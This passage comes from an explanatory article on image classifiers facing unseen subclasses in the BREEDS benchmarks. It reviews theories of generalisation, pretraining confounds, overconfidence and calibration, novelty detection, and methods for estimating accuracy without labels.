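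To check the condition on Living-17, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered pictures of two groups apart and treated a higher error rate as a rough sign of stronger connection. The average error was 36.6% for seen and unseen subclasses of the same superclass, 21.4% for different superclasses on the same side of the seen/unseen split, and 19.6% for different superclasses on opposite sides. These results meet the condition on average, but a few superclasses could still violate it.

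In another experiment, on four Living-17 superclasses, they pretrained only on the pictures that a classifier most confidently identified as source or target. This removed the pictures most likely to connect source and target. Target accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of pictures at random, which supports the explanation.

### What the related theories assume

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* analyses a classifier that starts with the right labels for most seen pictures and must give the same answer to pictures that alterations can turn into one another. A label can then spread from one picture to the next. The theory pairs each unseen group with a seen group that has the same label, and assumes "expansion" within each pair. If *A* is any part of the pair that makes up at most half of it, the pictures in *A* together with their neighbours must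 be at least *c* times as numerous as those in *A*, up to the whole pair, with *c* greater than 1. No part of the pair can then be cut off from the rest. The error on the target is at most

max((*c* + 1)/(*c* − 1), 3) × 8*r*μ/*m*.

Here *r* limits how much more common a group can be in the target than its partner is in the source, μ limits how often alterations lead to a picture with a different correct label, and *m* is the margin by which the starting classifier favours the right label on seen groups. With *c* = 2, *r* = 1, *m* = 0.9 and μ = 0.01, the bound is 27%, so the guarantee is useful only if alterations almost never lead from one superclass to another.

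It fails when no chain of similar pictures connects the unseen group to its partner. The classifier could then call every polar bear a dog and still be consistent. Unlabelled pictures can supply the missing links. For example, brown bears, which are among the unlabelled target pictures in Living-17, might connect black bears to polar bears.

In *Beyond Separability*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for contrastive features with a linear final layer. They mainly assume that every picture of an unseen bear is connected much more strongly to seen bears than to any other seen superclass (eight times as strongly is enough). They also assume that different subclasses form fairly separate clusters, and that the connections between seen and unseen bears are not too weak compared with the overlap between clusters.

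They describe this as weaker than the assumption for label propagation, which they say requires polar bears to be more strongly connected to black bears than black bears are to seen dogs. HaoChen's condition allows black bears and seen dogs to look very alike, as long as polar bears are closer to the black bears than to the dogs. The condition fails in example B because the polar bears there are closer to the dogs. A version of the theorem that uses average connections also requires the images within each subclass to be well connected to each other, because an isolated group, such as polar bears photographed under water, could otherwise get the wrong label.

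All these conditions concern the true superclasses of the unseen pictures, so someone with only unlabelled pictures of a new species can't fully check them.

### The same pictures can give very different scores

A model can still score poorly after pretraining on the unseen subclasses. HaoChen and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on unlabelled images from the source and target subclasses, then compared ways of training the final layer on the labelled source images. An ordinary linear layer scored 54.7% on Living-17 and 46.4% on Entity-30, lower than networks trained from scratch.

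Their own method takes the average features *b<sub>j</sub>* of each superclass in the source and scores a picture by

φ(*x*) · Σ<sup>*t*−1</sup>*b<sub>j</sub>*,

where the matrix Σ describes how the features vary over all the unlabelled pictures. A larger *t* gives more weight to the directions in which features vary most. In effect, the method asks where a random walk of *t* steps along the connections between pictures would end, among seen bears or among seen dogs. Very long walks lose track of where they began, so *t* can't be too large. With *t* = 2, target accuracy was 72.0% on Living-17 and 65.1% on Entity-30. The features were the same, so the gains of 17 and 19 points came entirely from the final layer.

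The experiment on label propagation used Entity-30 and FixMatch, a method that trains the network to predict the same label for lightly and heavily altered versions of a picture. Target accuracy was 56.7% after training on the labelled source and 72.6% with FixMatch. Both networks began with SwAV features learned from all of ImageNet without labels, so even the baseline had trained on pictures of the unseen subclasses. About four points of the gain came from an extra step that pushes the predicted labels towards the same proportions as in the source. This step suits BREEDS, where the superclasses are balanced in both source and target, but the proportions would rarely match for newly encountered species.

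The baseline of 56.7% is also much lower than the 65.9% that *Connect, Not Collapse* reports for SwAV features from a larger collection. One likely reason is that the 56.7% comes from retraining the whole network and the 65.9% from training only a final layer. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning a whole pretrained network can distort its features and make it less accurate on data unlike the training set. Their remedy is to train the final layer before fine-tuning everything, so that a random final layer doesn't disturb the features. The two SwAV experiments also used different versions of Entity-30 and different training settings, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from distortion.

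### ImageNet labels

A network pretrained on the full ImageNet-1K with its labels was trained on about 1,300 pictures labelled "ice bear". It could pass the BREEDS test by predicting one of the 1,000 original classes and then using a lookup table, the function *g*, to convert "ice bear" to "bear". Its score would then measure ordinary recognition of familiar classes, with no generalisation to new ones.

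Researchers usually replace the final layer and train it on superclass labels from the source. This makes the test a little harder, because the network learned during pretraining to separate polar bears from black bears, and the ImageNet labels do not group them together. The scores of Lee and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-50 before any tuning on target images therefore measure how well a rule learned from some familiar classes extends to other familiar classes. They do not predict accuracy on a species missing from ImageNet.

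### Captions that may name the subclass

CLIP can classify pictures without labelled examples by comparing the features of a picture with those of a phrase such as "a photo of a bear". Wang and colleagues tested the ViT-B/16 version this way, then adapted it with at most 16 labelled source images per superclass. Each cell gives source accuracy, then target accuracy.

| Method | Living-17 (%) | Entity-30 (%) |
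|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 89.8 → 93.7 | 70.2 → 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning the image network | 92.7 → 94.0 | 81.9 → 75.6 |
| Fine-tuning its top layers only | 92.1 → 94.2 | 82.5 → 76.2 |
| SWAT, which adds retrieved web images | 96.9 → 89.1 | 92.8 → 69.4 |
| VEST, their own method with retrieved images | 96.8 → 92.1 | 92.7 → 72.4 |

When CLIP is given only the category names, it has not trained on the source, so the division into seen and unseen subclasses does not apply. Any gap between its source and target scores reflects how difficult the subclasses are for CLIP. On Living-17, CLIP scored 3.9 points higher on the target than on the source, which is more than the noise of about 1.8 points. On Entity-30, the two scores were equal. This suggests that networks trained from scratch do not do badly on the target merely because the target animals are harder to recognise.

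The class names probably also explain why CLIP does much better on Living-17 than on Entity-30. People write "bear" and "parrot" in captions, but few would caption a sparrow "passerine" or a poodle "carnivore". A few labelled source images show CLIP what such words cover in Entity-30, which may be why fine-tuning added 5 to 6 points on the benchmark's unseen subclasses.

Training more heavily on the source brought the gap back. SWAT gained 7 points on the seen subclasses of Living-17 and lost almost 5 on the unseen ones. On Entity-30 it gained nearly 23 points on the seen subclasses and none on the unseen ones, which opened a gap of 23 points. For a pretrained model, then, a gap can mean that training on some subclasses damaged what the model had learned about others in pretraining, which can't happen to a network trained from scratch.

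The retrieved images make these results harder to interpret. SWAT and VEST use images that Wang and colleagues found by searching the captions of LAION-400M, a public web collection, for ImageNet class names. If the images for Living-17 included polar bears labelled "bear", the model trained directly on an unseen subclass. The fall in target accuracy suggests that most of the retrieved images were of seen subclasses.

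The same search found roughly 550 pictures for a typical ImageNet class, so captions on the web often name these subclasses. CLIP learned from a different collection, but its captions probably often name them too. Wang and colleagues state that CLIP's pretraining data do not overlap with the ImageNet-related datasets. Even if no photograph appears in both, CLIP could have learned what a polar bear is from other photographs.

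### Why the scores cannot be compared

The next table lists target accuracies for networks with different prior exposure. All of them were trained or tuned on labelled source images, except the version of CLIP given only category names.

| Exposure to the unseen subclasses | Model and method | Living-17 (%) | Entity-30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-50, ordinary training (2020) | 58.2 | 51.2 |
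| None | ResNet-50, SwAV on source images | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Unlabelled target images | ResNet-50, SENTRY | 75.5 | 56.1 |
| Unlabelled target images | ResNet-50, SwAV on source and target | 75.1 | 62.0 |
| Unlabelled target images | ResNet-50, averaged features with *t* = 2 | 72.0 | 65.1 |
| Larger unlabelled collection that includes them | ResNet-50, SwAV | 82.0 | 65.9 |
| All of ImageNet unlabelled, then target images again | ResNet-50, FixMatch | – | 72.6 |
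| ImageNet pretraining | ResNet-50 of Lee and colleagues | 80.7 | 58.6 |
| Captioned web images | CLIP, category names only | 93.7 | 70.3 |
| Captioned web images | CLIP, top layers tuned on source | 94.2 | 76.2 |

The four SwAV experiments show how misleading a comparison between rows can be. On Living-17, changing only the unlabelled pictures raised the score from 62.7% to 82.0%, far more than the 3.5 points gained by training with the class tree. A new method tested on an ImageNet-pretrained network could therefore appear to gain 20 points over the from-scratch results of 2020 even if it had no effect.

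Two nearly equal scores can also mean different things. On Living-17, Lee and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 93.2% after tuning on labelled target images, about the same as CLIP given only the category names. The ResNet-50 learned the target subclasses from those images, and CLIP probably learned them from captions during pretraining, so neither score measures recognition of a new subclass.

A fair test of a method compares it with ordinary training from the same pretrained network, using the same unlabelled pictures and the same rule for choosing settings. To learn how a pretrained model would handle a species that nobody has photographed, researchers would have to exclude the held-out subclasses from pretraining as well. The source-only SwAV experiment did this on a small scale, and its accuracy was close to that of ordinary training from scratch.

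## Does the classifier become less confident on unseen subclasses?

Classifiers become less confident on unseen subclasses, but their confidence falls far less than their accuracy. For a ResNet-50 on Living-17, Su and colleagues found that accuracy was 32.4 points lower on unseen subclasses than on seen ones, while average confidence was only 8.9 points lower. A larger drop in confidence would make the errors less harmful, because users could then check the doubtful answers.

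### Confidence and calibration

A network turns its scores *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>J</sub>* for the *J* superclasses into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p<sub>j</sub>* = e<sup>*s<sub>j</sub>*</sup> / (e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>*s<sub>J</sub>*</sup>).

The classifier's answer is the superclass to which it assigns the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If fewer are correct, it is overconfident.

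The usual measure is expected calibration error. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Su and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width.

| Confidence | Pictures | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
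| High | 150 | 96% | 70% | 26 |
| Low | 50 | 60% | 40% | 20 |

The calibration error is 0.75 × 26 + 0.25 × 20 = 24.5 points. This equals the network's average confidence (87%) minus its accuracy (62.5%) because the network is overconfident in both bins. If it were underconfident in one of them, the two differences would partly cancel in that subtraction but not in the calibration error.

### How far confidence falls

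On Living-17, the ResNet-50's average confidence fell from 93.4% on seen subclasses to 84.4% on unseen ones, but its accuracy on the unseen ones was only 56.8%. Its calibration error rose from 4.5 to 27.6 points. Confidence fell less than accuracy for every network and dataset that Su and colleagues tested, with drops of 2 to 16 points in confidence and 7 to 40 points in accuracy. The vision transformer was the most overconfident network on Living-17, with an average confidence of 82.0% and an accuracy of 42.5% on unseen subclasses.

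The earlier invented example of bears and dogs shows how this can happen. The original final layer gave both the Pekinese and the polar bear a result of −5. With two labels, the network therefore assigns each animal a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−5</sup>), or 99.3%, of being a dog.

Confidence also becomes a poorer guide to which answers are wrong. On the seen subclasses of Living-17, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 93% of the time. On the unseen subclasses, this fell to 75% (50% would be chance). More elaborate scores may not do better. Jaeger and colleagues compared many ways of flagging errors on data that included Entity-13 and a version of CIFAR-100 with held-out subclasses, and this simple confidence score did best overall. But their comparison also covered many other kinds of shift, so it doesn't show which score is best for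 unseen subclasses.

At least one substantial study of calibration on unseen subclasses preceded that of Su and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first systematic one. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs on 29 breeds and tested it on eight others. They also trained one to tell mammals, birds, fishes and "herptiles" (reptiles and amphibians) apart, training on half of the ImageNet classes in each group and testing on the other half. Like Su and colleagues, they found lower accuracy, higher calibration error and far more errors made with high confidence on the new subclasses. In a third test, they trained a classifier to recognise gender from faces of people aged 18 to 59. When it was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong about people outside that age range.

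### Unseen subclasses and corrupted pictures

Networks tend to be overconfident on any data that differ from their training data, so the result might simply reflect lost accuracy. To check this, Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to the test pictures of seen subclasses, each at five strengths. For each corruption, they estimated how far confidence would fall at the strength that lowered accuracy as much as the unseen subclasses did. If a blur lowered accuracy by 25 points at one strength and 40 at the next, for example, they interpolated between the two to estimate the confidence at a loss of 32 points. They excluded corruptions that never matched the required loss, leaving 11 of the 15 on Living-17, and averaged over the rest.

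| Dataset | Accuracy lost (points) | Confidence lost on unseen subclasses (points) | Confidence lost on corrupted pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 32 | 8.9 | 19.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 39 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| ImageNet-25 | 30 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| iNaturalist | 13 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Corruption lowered confidence about twice as much as unseen subclasses did on three of the four datasets, and the gap was smaller on Non-living-26. The iNaturalist figure is based on only three corruptions, because most of them reduced accuracy too much even at the lowest strength. All the results come from one architecture, but the difference is large and in the same direction on all four datasets.

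The network is also overconfident on corrupted pictures. On Living-17, corruption lowered its accuracy by 32 points but its confidence by only 19. The overconfidence is worse on unseen subclasses, probably because those pictures are sharp and show clear features that the network associates with some superclass, even if it is the wrong one. A blurred picture is more likely to produce weak scores for every label.

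### Recalibration

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number *T* before the network turns them into probabilities. A *T* above 1 lowers confidence without changing any answer. In the invented example, *T* = 2 would lower the confidence in "dog" from 99.3% to 92.4% for both the Pekinese and the polar bear. Vector scaling is more flexible because it uses a separate multiplier and offset for each label.

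Su and colleagues fitted both methods to held-out images of seen subclasses. Each cell gives a ResNet-50's calibration error in points, first on seen subclasses and then on unseen ones.

| Dataset | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 4.5 → 27.6 | 2.2 → 19.6 | 3.7 → 25.3 |
| Non-living-26 | 4.4 → 26.5 | 1.6 → 18.7 | 3.4 → 25.0 |
| ImageNet-25 | 2.5 → 21.7 | 1.4 → 17.8 | 1.0 → 16.6 |
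| iNaturalist | 10.3 → 19.3 | 1.4 → 8.3 | 4.8 → 12.5 |

Temperature scaling takes little compute and helps on every dataset, so it is generally worth using. But on the three ImageNet tasks, the network's confidence is still off by 18 to 20 points on unseen subclasses. Vector scaling did better than temperature scaling only on ImageNet-25, which has by far the most images for fitting it. Su and colleagues suggest that vector scaling may overfit the seen subclasses.

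A larger temperature would mostly solve the problem for unseen subclasses. When Su and colleagues fitted *T* to labelled pictures of the unseen subclasses, they got about 2 to 3 instead of 1.2 to 1.7, and the calibration error on those subclasses fell to between 2 and 5 points. The same temperature raised the error on seen subclasses to about 10 points. A user would therefore need to know which pictures show unseen subclasses and have labels for some of them.

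They add that no temperature can repair the ranking of right and wrong answers, because changing the temperature leaves the order of the confidence scores unchanged. That is strictly true only with two labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that with more labels, temperature scaling can change how pictures rank by confidence. Still, such reordering seems unlikely to make up for a drop from 93% to 75%.

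Another common approach gives more weight to calibration pictures that resemble the test picture. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) does this for conformal prediction, in which the classifier outputs a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. The paper's guarantees apply when the test data are a new mixture of groups that all occur in the calibration data, so they do not cover unseen subclasses.

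Ensembles may be more promising. Li and Hoiem averaged the probabilities of ten networks that differed only in their initial weights and the randomness of training. An ensemble of calibrated networks gave the best confidence estimates overall, and temperature scaling was the best method that needs only one network at test time. Su and colleagues did not test ensembles, so it is unclear how much ensembles would reduce the error on BREEDS.

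### Detecting unseen subclasses

If a program could tell that a picture shows an unseen subclass, it could apply the larger temperature or ask a person. Su and colleagues tested three standard novelty scores on a ResNet-50. The first is low confidence. The second, the energy score, uses log(e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>*s<sub>J</sub>*</sup>), which is low when no label scores highly. The third, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a picture's features lie from the average of the nearest training class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary.

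The table shows how often a randomly chosen picture of an unseen subclass gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen picture of a seen one. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| Dataset | Low confidence | Energy | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 0.723 | 0.698 | 0.456 |
| Non-living-26 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.463 |
| ImageNet-25 | 0.723 | 0.711 | 0.453 |
| iNaturalist | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.473 |

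A score of about 0.72 is too low to be very useful. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the pictures of seen subclasses, low confidence flagged only 12% to 16% of the pictures of unseen subclasses on the ImageNet tasks and 6% on iNaturalist. When Su and colleagues kept only pictures that the network classified correctly, the two output-based scores fell by at most 0.04, so they respond to novelty and not just to errors.

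The feature distance did slightly worse than chance. Su and colleagues explain that a network trained only on superclass labels merges the subclasses of each superclass in feature space. The features of an unseen kind of bear can then fall among those of the seen kinds and appear no more novel.

This explanation is incomplete. A polar bear that landed among the bears would be labeled "bear", so the misclassified ones must land near some other superclass. Retraining the final layer also restored most of the lost accuracy on Living-17, so the features still largely separate unseen bears from unseen dogs. The distance to the nearest average evidently misses much of the information in the features.

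Results from a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K give the explanation some support. The network has learned to separate 1,000 narrow classes, so it should merge such classes less. On ImageNet-25, where the unseen subclasses are not among those 1,000 classes, pretraining raised the feature distance from 0.45 to 0.75. Confidence also fell further on unseen subclasses, by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. Calibration error still rose from seen to unseen subclasses, by 12.8 points instead of 19.2, so pretraining removed only a third of that rise.

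Merging is a less convincing explanation of the overconfidence itself. In another experiment, Su and colleagues trained networks from scratch to name the seen subclasses, then kept the features fixed and fitted a new final layer to the superclasses. The first stage trained the networks to tell sloth bears from black bears. Yet for ResNet-50 on Living-17, calibration error rose by 22.7 points on unseen subclasses, compared with 23.1 for the network trained on superclass labels. The benefit of pretraining may therefore come from the larger number of classes and pictures rather than from narrow labels as such.

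### The number of seen subclasses

In ImageNet-25, the classifier was generally more overconfident on unseen subclasses when their superclass had fewer seen subclasses. The rank correlation across the 25 superclasses was −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect reverse order. The calibration error on unseen subclasses was 81 points for big cats, which have three seen subclasses, and 2 points for dogs, which have 117. Once Su and colleagues accounted for the number of subclasses, accuracy on seen subclasses did not help predict overconfidence.

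The number of seen subclasses only roughly predicts a category's calibration error on unseen ones. Vegetables, hoofed animals and fish each have 11 seen subclasses, but their calibration errors on unseen ones were 27.5, 19.8 and 7.0 points.

Superclasses with many seen subclasses could differ from the others in other ways. The experiment that varied how many subclasses were seen, from one to four, with a fixed number of training images per superclass, is better evidence that the number of seen subclasses itself matters.

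| Seen subclasses per superclass | Calibration error, seen (points) | Calibration error, unseen (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 25.8 |

Going from one subclass to four raised target accuracy by almost 20 points but lowered the calibration error on unseen subclasses by less than 7. If the error is roughly confidence minus accuracy, as in the main experiments, average confidence must have risen by about 13 points, which offset most of the calibration improvement from higher accuracy. Calibration error on seen subclasses stayed below 5 points throughout, so it did not reflect the overconfidence on unseen subclasses.

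### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a network were calibrated, its average confidence on many unlabelled pictures of new subclasses would be a good estimate of its accuracy on them. For the ResNet-50 on Living-17, this estimate would be 84%, but the actual accuracy is 57%.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, or ATC, which needs only a ranking of the pictures by confidence.

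1. Measure the network's error rate on new labelled pictures from the source, say 8%.
2. Find the threshold that 8% of those pictures fall below, say a confidence of 0.6.
3. Count how many unlabelled target pictures fall below the same threshold. If 20% do, the estimated target accuracy is 80%.

The method assumes that there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, in the target as in the source. If a network mislabels many polar bears with high confidence, the wrong answers above the threshold outnumber the right answers below it, and the estimate is too high.

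Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of estimating accuracy can work in every case. Suppose the target pictures show a white animal, and the source data don't show whether it is a bear or a dog. A network that always answers "dog" is either always right or always wrong, and the unlabelled pictures are identical in both cases. Without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy can be determined only if the right labels can be determined from the source data, the unlabelled pictures and some assumption about the shift.

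They tested ATC on networks trained from scratch on BREEDS. With a DenseNet-121 on Living-17, a version of ATC that measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the labels misjudged accuracy by an average of 4.2 points on seen subclasses and 11.4 on unseen ones. Average confidence was off by 10.5 and 26.1 points, even after temperature scaling. ATC's errors on unseen subclasses were smallest on Entity-13 (6.6 points) and largest on Non-living-26 (18.3). These figures are averages over 99 test sets, nearly all made of corrupted pictures, so they don't show how well the methods do on ordinary photographs. But the same corruptions were used for seen and unseen subclasses, so the errors on the two can still be compared.

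Another method trains two networks separately and uses their disagreement rate as an estimate of their error. On Living-17, its estimates were off by 9.9 points on seen subclasses and 23.5 on unseen ones, presumably because the two networks often make the same mistake. Ensembles may be of limited help for the same reason, since they become less confident only when their members disagree.

In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an outside model, CLIP. Their method, FRAP, rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble the network's, then averages the two, giving more weight to the more confident model. It scores each picture by how well the network's probabilities agree with this average, and applies a threshold as in ATC. The table gives the average error, in points, of each estimate on seen subclasses, then on unseen ones.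 The test sets again include corrupted pictures.

| Method | Living-17 | Non-living-26 | Entity-13 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 9.0 → 22.1 | 9.5 → 19.5 | 11.0 → 19.3 | 10.9 → 19.9 |
| ATC | 6.9 → 9.3 | 8.0 → 8.9 | 6.2 → 8.4 | 5.3 → 7.3 |
| COTT | 4.1 → 7.8 | 3.7 → 5.8 | 3.1 → 5.8 | 2.3 → 5.9 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 8.6 → 5.4 | 9.3 → 6.7 | 8.3 → 5.9 | 6.9 → 5.5 |
| Agreement with CLIP's labels | 4.7 → 1.8 | 7.8 → 0.9 | 10.4 → 5.2 | 10.5 → 3.2 |

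COTT, an older method, compares the network's probabilities with the label proportions in the source. It assumes that these proportions are the same in the target, which is true in BREEDS. COTT beat FRAP in all four tasks on seen subclasses, but on unseen subclasses each method won two.

The simplest method using CLIP was the most accurate on unseen subclasses. It treats CLIP's answers as the correct labels and counts how often the network's answers match them. This works because CLIP was probably trained on these subclasses. Where CLIP's labels are good enough to evaluate the network, a user could use CLIP as the classifier instead. The results don't show that the method works for species that neither the network nor CLIP was trained on.

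Labelling a few pictures is often a better way to estimate accuracy. If the true accuracy is 57%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen pictures will be off by about 4 points on average, and one from 25 pictures by about 8. ATC was off by 9 to 11 points on the unseen subclasses of Living-17. Labelling also requires no assumption about how the new subclasses differ from the old ones.
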